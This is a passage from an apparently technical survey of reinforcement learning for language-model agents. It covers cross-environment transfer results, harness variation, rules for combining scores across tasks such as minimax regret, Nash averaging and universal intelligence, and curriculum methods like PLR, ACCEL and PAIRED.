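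To add SciWorld, the researchers made a second starting checkpoint by training the model to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with its own earlier attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. Training this checkpoint in any of the four environments lowered its success in the other three, so "generalization" in this study mostly means losing less of the model's earlier success in other environments.

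### Two properties and their limits

Training in some environments hurt performance elsewhere much less than training in others, and Liu and colleagues link this to the amount of information in the state and to planning difficulty. They measure the first by the number of characters the agent has to read at each step, and the second by the number of steps the second checkpoint needs to complete a task without further training, counting every failure as 50 steps. The last column below averages the drops in success in the three other environments.

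| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Average drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 points |

SciWorld and Sokoban both give the agent quite a lot to read and require quite a lot of planning. WebShop gives the agent plenty to read but needs little planning, since the agent mostly goes through products until one fits. ALFWorld needs more planning than WebShop but gives the agent little to read.

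Realism made little difference to transfer. Training in ALFWorld, where agents do chores in a simulated house, lowered success in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, from 18.0% to 10.0%. Training in Sokoban, where agents push boxes around a grid, lowered it only to 13.0%, even though Sokoban seems less similar to laboratory work.

However, the ranking covers only four environments, so many other properties would fit it just as well, and Liu and colleagues call their own evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". The measure of planning is also crude. Each failure counts as 50 steps, so the measure depends heavily on how often the model fails, and the model could fail for reasons unrelated to planning.

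Another possible explanation is that a model forgets more when it learns more, since ALFWorld produced both the largest gain in training and the largest losses elsewhere. To check this, the researchers doubled the training in Sokoban, which raised the gain there to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's 60.6. The average drop elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still less than ALFWorld's but no smaller than WebShop's. The amount learned therefore seems to explain only some of the forgetting.

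### Irrelevant text, imitation and reasoning

Planning difficulty is hard to change without making a different game, but anybody can give an agent more to read. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to what the agent observed in half of its training attempts, leaving the goals, actions and rewards unchanged. The text might mention that the wall is blue, or that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. These are the results from the first checkpoint:

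| Training environment | Test environment | Success without added text | Success with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| Sokoban | WebShop | 15.0% | 24.8% |

The extra text did not lower success in the training environments. It recovered some of the lost success in WebShop and ALFWorld, but success in Sokoban fell both times, and no result in the table returned to its level before training. A distractor that shows a shopping page would also expose the agent to WebShop's text, so gains in WebShop are weaker evidence than gains in the other environments. When training started from the second checkpoint, the effect was large only for the agent trained in WebShop. Its success in ALFWorld was 17.0% without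 the extra text and 25.8% with it, compared with 21.9% before training. The technique adds almost no overhead and is worth trying, but it is a partial remedy at best.

Imitation before reinforcement learning protected performance in the environments it covered. Training in Sokoban lowered success in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0% when it started from the first checkpoint, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% when it started from the second, which had imitated WebShop attempts. These were the model's own attempts, including failures, so mere familiarity with an environment seems to help. The effect reversed in Sokoban, which was not in the imitation data. Training in ALFWorld raised success in Sokoban from 12.5% to 14.0% when it started from the first checkpoint, but lowered it from 14.1% to 9.8% when it started from the second. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will work should therefore make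 the imitation data as broad as possible.

The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning, so that the model gave its actions without writing out any thoughts first. In ALFWorld, this raised success after training from 73.0% to 77.0%. In WebShop, the same agent's success dropped from 15.2% to 0.8%. From the second checkpoint, it dropped from 30.5% to 1.0%. An agent that acts without reasoning can apparently learn habits that work very well in one environment but are useless in another. There were four exceptions. Three were in Sokoban, where agents trained in WebShop or SciWorld did better without reasoning, and one was in WebShop, where an agent trained in Sokoban scored 17.2% without reasoning and 15.0% with it. The researchers also turned reasoning off during the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training without reasoning from the effect of testing without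 it.

### Transfer between visual puzzles

In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained on groups of environments instead of one at a time, and saw much more positive transfer. Gym-V is a collection of 179 environments that present their states as images. For the main experiment, the researchers used six categories of puzzles that take a single answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images, on all but two of the environments in one category, then tested it on the two held-out environments from each of the six categories.

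They summarize each training category by its "transfer breadth", the sum of all the improvements over the untrained model, with losses counted as zero. By this measure, cognition comes first. This category includes questions about rotated shapes and Rubik's Cubes. But the sum includes improvement in the category that the model trained on, which isn't transfer between categories. The ranking changes when that part is left out:

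| Training category | Sum of gains, own category included | Sum of gains in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 28.7 | 27.8 |
| Graphs | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Puzzles | 28.6 | 21.7 |
| Logic | 27.2 | 18.2 |
| Cognition | 33.1 | 16.4 |
| Geometry | 17.1 | 10.5 |

Training on algorithmic tasks, such as simulating a grid of cells step by step, now ranks first, and training on cognition falls to fifth. This ranking somewhat understates the benefit of training on cognition, because the corrected sum excludes that model's gains on the cognition tests, where every kind of training raised scores by between 4.6 and 16.7 points. On the four categories that neither model had trained on, the cognition model gained 14.2 points in total and the algorithmic model gained 12.3, so the order at the top doesn't mean much.

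Geometry comes last either way, and training on it lowered scores by 3.4 points on puzzles, 1.1 on algorithmic tasks and 0.3 on graphs. Meng and colleagues suggest that the answer to many geometry tasks is a single number that the model can more or less read off the picture, and that this habit fails on tasks that need several steps. The number of training environments alone doesn't explain the difference, since geometry had six and cognition, which transferred better, had only eight. With two test environments per category, a drop of 1.1 points could easily be noise.

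The model trained on puzzles gained 9.9 points on the logic tests, more than the 9.0 gained by the model trained on logic. Part of these gains may come from general improvement, such as learning to give answers in the required form, which would also explain why cognition and logic scores rose whatever the models were trained on.

The researchers ran a second experiment with four games that take many moves, training on one game and testing on all four. The scores are returns multiplied by 100.

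| Training game | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Eleven of the twelve transfers are positive. The exception is the transfer from FrozenLake to 2048. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes, while in 2048 each move slides every numbered tile on the board. Meng and colleagues think the agent learned cautious, local movement, which is a poor strategy in 2048. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

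These results look far better than those of Liu and colleagues, perhaps partly because the models had different scores before training. Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints that could already do some of the work in each environment, so that losses would show up. A model that starts with a score of 0.3 in FrozenLake has almost no skill there to lose. Anyone comparing studies of transfer should first check the scores before training.

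### Thirty-six environments at four dollars each

Neither experiment covered many kinds of rules. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cheap way to create environments with more kinds. A language model turns a theme into a description of the rules. Coding agents then write the environment and a level generator, along with an estimate of each level's maximum reward. They run the result and repair it until it works.

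Each environment then has to pass three checks. It must run without crashing, its levels must be valid, and a weaker language model must not consistently earn more reward in it than a stronger one. The researchers discard environments that fail the third check because they assume the rewards are close to random, but this could also exclude a sound environment where the stronger model has a particular weakness. Of 100 themes, 65 passed, and the average cost was $4.12 per environment. The researchers kept 36 environments with 358 levels, chosen for variety and moderate difficulty. In late 2025, seven language models earned between 12% and 49% of the estimated maximum reward.

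Eight of the 36 environments use words misleadingly, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. Models scored higher on these than on the rest, apparently because the generator had made these environments simpler. But reversing only the wording of ordinary environments lowered scores by 68.8%. This suggests that much of what looks like skill in a new environment is knowledge of what words usually mean, which transfers well unless the rules contradict it.

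The researchers also tested whether one learning method works in every environment. In most of their methods, a second language model read the agent's past attempts and rewrote the agent's prompt or code, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. On six environments, the best single method raised the average score by about 7 to 8 points. On all 36, the best method raised it by only 3.0 points, from 39.4% to 42.4%. Choosing the best of four methods separately for each environment would have given 47.8%.

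AutoEnv concludes that fixed learning methods don't scale to varied environments. The evidence is suggestive, but the experiments on six environments used different models from the experiment on 36, and one of the six-environment experiments tried eight methods instead of four. The 47.8% figure is also biased upward, because it comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. The agents learned separately in each environment, so the study doesn't measure whether practice in one helps in another. It does show that a designer can afford hundreds of environments with different rules.

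### Changing the software around the agent

A designer can also change the rules without building a new world. A language-model agent works through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools, shows it results and manages its memory. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the harness while keeping the tasks the same. A new harness changes what the agent can observe and do, so it often makes a new environment by Zhang and colleagues' definition, although Bai, Song and colleagues regard varying the harness as separate from adding environments.

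They divided the harness into five components and wrote three versions of each:

| Component | Plain version | Examples of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Direct rules | The same rules inside a story or a product description |
| Tools | Clear names | Meaningless names, plus fake tools that do nothing |
| Results | Raw output | Output wrapped in irrelevant technical details |
| Memory | Full history | Summaries of everything but the last few turns |
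| Procedure | Free | A required plan, with progress checks every three steps |

This gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. Training on all of them would leave little of a fixed budget for each, so the researchers looked for a small, balanced set in which every pair of versions from two different components appears equally often. Two components with three versions each have nine such pairs, so the size of the set must be a multiple of nine. Such a set also needs at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 harnesses, so nine is too few. The smallest possible set has 18 harnesses, with each pair appearing twice.

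The researchers trained two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on office-style tasks involving files and tools. They used two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, the second of which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. Each task appeared under two similar harnesses. They tested the agents on three benchmarks, using 18 held-out combinations of the same harness components and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose harness was not used in training. The table gives average scores over the benchmarks.

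| Model and algorithm | Held-out combinations, trained with 1 harness | Held-out combinations, trained with 18 | Claude Code, trained with 1 harness | Claude Code, trained with 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, GRPO | 31.1 | 40.9 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| 4 billion, PPO | 35.1 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 35.2 |
| 30 billion, GRPO | 39.1 | 44.4 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| 30 billion, PPO | 36.3 | 41.1 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

Varying the harness during training helped in every case, and agents trained this way did almost as well in the plain harness as those trained only there. On one benchmark, the larger model scored 59.6% in the plain harness after varied training and 59.8% after training in that harness alone. Training in a single harness could slightly lower an agent's score in other harnesses. On JobBench-Easy, a benchmark of professional tasks, the smaller model scored 6.8% in Claude Code before any training and 5.8%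 after GRPO training in the plain harness.

The choice of harnesses mattered as well as the number. On the same benchmark as the 59.6% result, the smaller model scored 52.8% on held-out combinations after training with the balanced set, and 47.9% after training with 18 harnesses picked at random. Training on all 243 with the same budget also gave worse results than the balanced set, even though the 243 included the test combinations.

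The comparison with a single harness somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the plain harness was a poor one to train in. Bai and colleagues trained the smaller model in three other single harnesses, and all three gave better results than the plain one. The best of them had fake tools, irrelevant details in the output, heavily summarized memory and required progress checks. The model trained in it scored 36.1 in Claude Code, about one point below the 37.2 from training in all 18, but it was still five points behind on the held-out combinations. A designer who can maintain only one harness might get better results from a cluttered one than a plain one.

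## Combining results from many environments into one objective

Training in one environment often helps a model in some settings and hurts it in others. For example, training in ALFWorld made a language model worse at WebShop. We can't say whether such a model became more capable overall until we decide how much each environment counts.

Suppose three tasks have best achievable returns of 100, 10 and 1. Policy P is perfect on the first task and useless on the others, while policy Q is fairly good at all three.

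| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Return of P | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of Q | 60 | 8 | 0.9 |
| P as a share of the best | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q as a share of the best | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Most people would call Q more broadly capable, but some sensible rules for combining the scores rank P higher.

### Averages and their hidden weights

The simplest rule is average return. With equal weight on every task, P averages 33.3 and Q averages 23.0. This rule is right when the agent will face the tasks equally often and a point of reward is worth the same in each, as it would be if rewards were dollars. In most collections of games, points from one game aren't comparable to points from another, so the games with the largest scores dominate the average. Stooke and colleagues rejected the plain average for XLand partly for this reason.

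The usual remedy is to divide V_i(π), the return of policy π on task i, by V_i*, the best achievable return on that task, before averaging over the n tasks:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{V_i(\pi)}{V_i^*}$$

With normalized scores, Q averages 0.77 and P averages 0.33. Normalizing changes the task weights but doesn't remove them. Ranking policies by raw average is the same as ranking them by a weighted average of normalized scores, with 90% of the weight on task 1, 9% on task 2 and 1% on task 3. The normalized average gives each task a third. If tasks 2 and 3 split the remaining weight equally, P ranks above Q whenever task 1 has more than 68% of the weight, and the designer can't determine from the scores whether it should.

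Researchers rarely know the best achievable return, so they often normalize by the best score anyone has reached. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which compares harnesses for language-model agents, does this and notes that adding or removing candidates can change the reference scores. A task that nobody can solve has no normalized score, because the calculation is 0 divided by 0.

Both averages can hide failures. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five levels, where a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, and each fails a different level. The reliable policy averages 75 across the levels, while each of the others averages 80. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the mean score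 of the five unreliable policies is 80 on every level, so under any weights at least one of them beats the reliable policy.

A different kind of mean can penalize such failures. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the family

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where s_i is the normalized score on task i. The exponent p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, at p = 0 (taken as a limit) it is the geometric mean, at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The geometric mean is 0 for P and 0.76 for Q.

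Fourati applied these means to published scores for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, in ten areas of cognition. The model gets 58% by the ordinary average, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean. The 16% is largely an artifact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero in one area, long-term memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001 to avoid this. Replacing them with 0.001 instead would have doubled the result to about 32%.

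### Counting the same skill twice

Equal weighting is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on how the designer divided the world into tasks. If the designer adds four near-copies of task 1, making seven tasks in all, P's normalized average rises to 0.71 and Q's falls to 0.67, although neither policy has changed. Philosophers have studied the same problem in choices where the probabilities are unknown. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) points out that if every possibility is treated as equally likely, splitting one into two duplicates can reverse the ranking of the options.

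*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes Nash averaging to deal with duplicate tasks. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and wants a low one. Each player may choose at random, and at equilibrium neither can gain by changing their own probabilities. The task player's equilibrium probabilities become the tasks' weights. Copies of a task share the weight a single copy would get, so adding more copies makes no difference.

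With the normalized scores of P and Q, the equilibrium gives task 1 a weight of two thirds, task 2 one third and task 3 zero. Under these weights, both policies tie at 0.67. When Balduzzi and colleagues re-examined results on Atari games, human players also tied with the best agents, which had seemed better than humans under ordinary averaging.

Ignoring task 3, where Q beats P by the widest margin, seems wrong. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls this "adversarial task selection" and adds that a method unaffected by copies cannot give an important task more weight. If half of an agent's work will be scheduling, the designer may want scheduling to count many times over. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) nevertheless argues that such methods are increasingly needed, because language models have to handle a wide variety of prompts that test overlapping skills. These methods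 are convenient because designers can include every available test without first removing the duplicates.

### The worst case

Another approach is to rank policies by their lowest score, min V_i(π), which decision theorists call maximin. Q's lowest score is 0.9 and P's is 0, so Q ranks above P. This rule is attractive because a policy's average can't fall below its lowest score, whatever the weights turn out to be.

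If we add a fourth task that no policy can solve, every policy scores 0 on it, so every policy's lowest score is 0. Training on the lowest score would then give the agent no signal to improve, which is why Stooke and colleagues rejected this objective as well.

One way to break ties is to compare the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. This rule, called leximin, ranks Q above P again. But it still gives up any gain on other tasks for a tiny gain on the worst one. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, while the other scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin and leximin both select the first policy.

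A designer could instead leave hopeless tasks out of the calculation, and there is a principled case for this. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studied rules of this kind through axioms, which are general conditions that a good rule might have to meet. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that a later version of these axioms leads to maximin only if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap. If some situations always give lower payoffs than all the others, ignoring them is consistent with the axioms. This supports leaving out tasks known to be impossible, but in practice a designer may be unable to tell an impossible task from a hard one.

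### Minimax regret

Regret handles the impossible task automatically. The rule, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ \left[V_i^* - V_i(\pi)\right]$$

The best achievable return on the impossible task is 0, so every policy has zero regret there and the comparison depends only on the other three tasks. The scale of the rewards matters again. With raw rewards, P's largest regret is 10, on task 2, and Q's is 40, on task 1, so P wins. With normalized scores, P's largest regret is 1 and Q's is 0.4, so Q wins.

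Minimax regret gives sensible answers in both examples from Dennis and colleagues. The policy that scores 75 on every level has a largest regret of 25, compared with 100 for the policies that sometimes fail. The policy that scores 100 and −1 has a largest regret of 1, compared with 100 for the one that achieves nothing. Dennis and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of scores within either group. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then so does any policy that minimizes the largest regret. This is because the first policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while failing on a solvable level gives a regret of at least the gap.

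P and Q show why the condition about the gap matters. If Q's returns count as successes, the condition does not hold before normalizing, because Q's 0.9 on task 3 is much closer to failure than to its 60 on task 1. Minimax regret then selects P, which fails two of the three tasks. After normalizing, successes range from 0.6 to 1 and failures are at 0, so the gap of 0.6 is wider than the spread of 0.4, and minimax regret selects Q.

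Under minimax regret, a third policy can change how two others compare. Suppose researchers believe that 10 is the best possible return on task 2 until somebody finds a policy that gets 60. P's largest raw regret rises from 10 to 60 and Q's rises from 40 to 52, so Q now beats P, although neither policy has changed. Of the eight decision rules Gray discusses in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, only minimax regret can rank two options differently depending on what other options are available. Philosophers may find this irrational, but for a designer it is mostly a practical nuisance, because training methods have to estimate regret against the best return known so far.

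A more serious flaw is that minimax regret depends only on the largest regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with two kinds of maze. In the first, the agent must turn left or right at a junction without knowing where the goal is. The reward is 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can do no better than choose at random, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1. The second kind is an ordinary maze with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. An agent that never solves the ordinary mazes has a regret of 0.9 on them, so its largest regret is still 1, the same as that of an agent that solves them all.

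Beukman and colleagues refine the rule by applying it repeatedly. They first minimize the largest regret across all levels. They then fix the agent's behavior in every situation that could occur on the levels where regret is largest, minimize the largest regret on the remaining levels, and repeat until they have covered every level. The resulting policy keeps the original guarantee and also has to learn to solve ordinary mazes. This is a clear improvement, but the levels with the largest regret still come first, however rare they are.

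### Percentiles of normalized score

Stooke and colleagues decided against combining XLand results into a single number. They wanted agents that fail completely on as few tasks as possible, are competent on as many as possible, and have broad ability rather than narrow expertise. Their method has three steps.

The first is to normalize scores. For each goal, the researchers average an agent's return over many worlds, using whichever co-players and co-player goals make that average lowest. They divide this by the best result that any mixture of known agents can guarantee on the same goal. A mixture chooses one of several agents at random with fixed probabilities, and the best mixture is the equilibrium of a game much like the one in Nash averaging. As training produces stronger agents, the best mixture improves too, so an agent's normalized score can fall even if the agent stays the same.

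Next, the researchers sort the agent's normalized scores and record the score at each whole percentile from 0 to 50. These 51 numbers run from the agent's lowest score to its median. If the first score above zero is at the 8th percentile, the agent earns some reward in at least 92% of games.

The last step is the comparison. Agent π is better than agent π′ only if

$$\text{perc}_k(\pi) \ge \text{perc}_k(\pi') \ \text{ for every } k \text{ from 0 to 50}$$

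and the inequality is strict for at least one k. In the example, all of P's recorded percentiles are 0, while Q's start at 0.6 and end at 0.8, so Q is better. P's perfect score on task 1 lies above the median, where the rule ignores it. If the researchers had recorded percentiles up to 100, P would have been ahead at the top, 1 to 0.9, and neither policy would have been better.

Many pairs of agents remain incomparable even with the cutoff. For example, a policy R that earns 50, 9 and 0.9, or 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 after normalizing, has a lower minimum score than Q but a higher median, so neither is better. Their normalized averages are also equal, so a designer who has to release one of them needs another reason to choose. Percentiles also discard which tasks produced which scores. A policy with normalized scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on the three tasks has the same percentiles as Q, although it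 scores highest on the task where Q scores lowest.

This method also weights tasks, through the choice of test set. With the four extra copies of task 1, P's median rises to 1 while Q's is 0.6, and the two policies become incomparable. Stooke and colleagues' test set pairs 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven co-players, for 11,746 tasks. They sampled equal numbers of games from categories that ranged from fully cooperative to fully competitive and from lopsided to balanced. A random sample of XLand would have contained a different mix, and the agents might have ranked differently on it.

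### Weighting every computable environment

One could try to escape the choice of test set by including every environment. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they take the range to be every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so equal weights are impossible. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight:

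$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$$

E is the set of environments, V_μ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The weighting favors simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that learns by this principle should do well on the measure.

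The measure gives specialists low scores, as intuition suggests it should. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere, so its score is very low. A program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that the weight on the simplest tasks may be excessive. K also cannot be computed exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that the definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

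A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language. Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. A few bits can reverse a ranking, although Legg and Hutter conclude from this bound that the choice of machine hardly matters. Suppose tasks 2 and 3 each take two bits more to describe than task 1. The weights are then 4:1:1, and Q beats P by 0.68 to 0.67 on normalized scores. If they take three bits more, the weights are 8:1:1 and P beats Q by 0.80 to 0.65.

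Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of reference machine can move an agent's score across almost the whole range. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. When the measure uses a different machine, AIXI can score almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a machine on which the policy scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

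The proof for an arbitrary policy uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives no further reward once it deviates. On a machine where this environment has a very short program, it gets most of the weight, so following the policy is nearly optimal. Insisting on a natural machine might rule out such a contrived one, but Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt to define a natural machine failed. Requiring short translations to and from a standard machine still leaves open which machine should be the standard.

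Leike and Hutter show that without weights, no policy is better than any other across all computable environments, if "better" means doing at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Wherever two policies first choose different actions, some environment gives the maximum reward forever after one action and nothing after the other. XLand's comparison can rank agents because it covers a limited set of tasks and compares score percentiles instead of scores on individual tasks.

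The weights determine how much each competence counts, so a designer has to choose them by considering what the agent is for. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents in commercial use, gives six areas of work equal weight, so each of its 11 human resources tasks counts about twice as much as each of its 23 procurement tasks. The paper's stated reason is that an agent ready for production needs competence in every area. A company that wanted an agent only for procurement would have good reason to use other weights.

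## Choosing which environments to train on next

The weights in an objective describe how much each kind of level should count in the end, but an agent doesn't have to train on levels in those proportions. A student whose exam covers ten topics equally shouldn't spend equal time on each if she already knows six of them.

Drawing levels uniformly from a large space wastes much of an agent's training for a similar reason. The agent already solves many of the levels and has almost no chance of solving many others, so its attempts at any one of these levels all turn out the same. Under GRPO, for example, if all 16 attempts at a task succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

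Uniform sampling can also miss the levels that matter most. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random layouts the agent can walk around the door, so it rarely needs the key and may never learn to use it.

### Filtering tasks in XLand

Stooke and colleagues dealt with this in XLand through dynamic task generation. A program proposes a random task, and the agent plays it ten times. A control policy that presses buttons at random also plays it ten times. The agent trains on the task only if it passes three tests:

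- The agent rarely gets a high return, so the task isn't too easy.
- The agent usually does better than the control policy, so the task isn't hopeless.
- The control policy does badly, so the task takes some skill.

Five thresholds define terms like "rarely" and "high". For example, they could be set to reject any task on which the agent earned more than 450 of the 900 available points in at least one of its ten attempts.

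Thresholds that help an agent early in training may hold back a stronger one, so the researchers trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent was clearly better than another across the percentiles of normalized score, the training program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. As training went on, the opponents in the accepted tasks became stronger and the goals could be met in fewer ways, although the researchers had not programmed the selection to favor either change.

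The researchers measured the benefit of dynamic task generation by training agents for 20 billion steps with and without it. Removing it lowered the agents' score at the 10th percentile by about 65%. Replacing the population with eight agents on fixed settings lowered that score by only about 20%.

However, the second test can reject tasks on which the agent currently gets no reward, including some it could learn with enough practice. The agent gets to train on these tasks only if its skill on easier ones carries over.

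### A game between a teacher and a student

Dennis and colleagues introduced unsupervised environment design, which treats the choice of levels as a game between a teacher that chooses levels and a student agent that trains on them. The teacher's reward determines what kind of levels the student gets. If every level earns the teacher the same reward, it may as well choose at random, which is domain randomization. If the teacher earns reward when the student fails, it tends to build impossible levels.

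Dennis and colleagues set the teacher's reward equal to the student's regret. The teacher gets no reward for a level that is impossible or that the student has mastered, so it has to find solvable levels that the student handles badly. If the game reaches a point where neither side can improve, the student has a minimax regret policy.

The best achievable return is hard to find because it usually requires training another agent until it has mastered the level. Doing that thousands of times would take far too much compute. Three early methods avoid this problem in different ways.

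PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, uses a second agent, called the antagonist:

1. The teacher, a neural network, builds a level.
2. The student and the antagonist both play it.
3. The antagonist's return minus the student's return is the estimate of regret.
4. The teacher trains to increase this estimate, while the two agents train to increase their own returns.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how capable the antagonist is, and the antagonist has trained on the same levels as the student. When Mead and colleagues ran PAIRED on the mazes with keys, it did extremely badly. They explain that an antagonist that has never needed a key is likely to fail wherever the student fails, so the teacher has little incentive to build mazes that need one. In plain mazes, PAIRED did about as well as random sampling.

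Prioritized level replay (PLR) has no teacher network. It keeps a buffer of useful levels and alternates at random between two activities:

1. Draw new random levels, let the agent play them, estimate its regret on each, and put the levels with the highest estimates in the buffer, removing the lowest.
2. Draw levels from the buffer, train the agent on them, and update their estimates.

The probability of replaying level i is

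$$P_i = (1-\tau)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \tau\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

The level with the highest estimated regret has rank 1. The count c is the number of levels the program has replayed so far, and C_i is the value of c when it last replayed level i. With three levels, β = 1 and τ = 0, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%, however large the gaps between the estimates are. The second term, weighted by τ, makes the program more likely to replay levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, whose estimates may be out of date. In the plain mazes of Mead and colleagues, PLR raised the success rate on eight hand-designed test mazes from 76% with random sampling to 83%.

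ACCEL adds one step to PLR. It takes levels with high estimated regret, makes small random edits such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited levels whose estimated regret is also high. Over many rounds, simple levels can grow into complicated ones. This depends on the space of levels being smooth in the sense used for XLand, because an edit that makes a level impossible is useless. In Mead and colleagues' version of Sokoban, agents trained with ACCEL averaged 51% on 20 held-out puzzles, compared with 36% for PLR and 0% for random sampling. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. ACCEL's edits could add or remove one box along with its target, which let the difficulty rise gradually.

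### Regret and its substitutes

PLR and ACCEL usually estimate regret from the agent's own attempts. Two estimates are common:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max(A_t, 0) \qquad\qquad \text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(R_{\max} - \hat V(o_t)\big)$$

Positive value loss (PVL) averages the advantages over an attempt, counting negative ones as zero. It is high when the agent did better than predicted, which makes it an odd measure of regret, since regret is how far the agent falls short of the best achievable return. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the highest return the agent has had on the level, R_max, with the return its network predicts at each step. This is a more sensible measure, but R_max is a poor estimate of the best achievable return until the agent has had a good attempt.

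In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot navigates to a goal using laser readings. Using an agent trained with PLR, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across ten bands of success rate. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and there is no discounting, regret on a solvable level is 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. A good estimate should therefore fall as p rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. PVL was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones.

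The researchers conclude that these methods spend a significant part of training on levels from which the agent can learn little more. They suspect the agent's network predicts returns badly when the robot sees little of its surroundings, which would make both estimates inaccurate. This analysis covers one agent in one environment, and the correlation between MaxMC and success rate was weak. However, Rutherford and colleagues also found that choosing levels by regret worked well where they could compute it exactly, which suggests that the problem is in the estimates.

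Their own method replaces regret with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is how often the agent gets a success to learn from and 1 − p is how much room it has to improve. The product is also the variance of the outcome, so it is zero when all attempts succeed or all fail.

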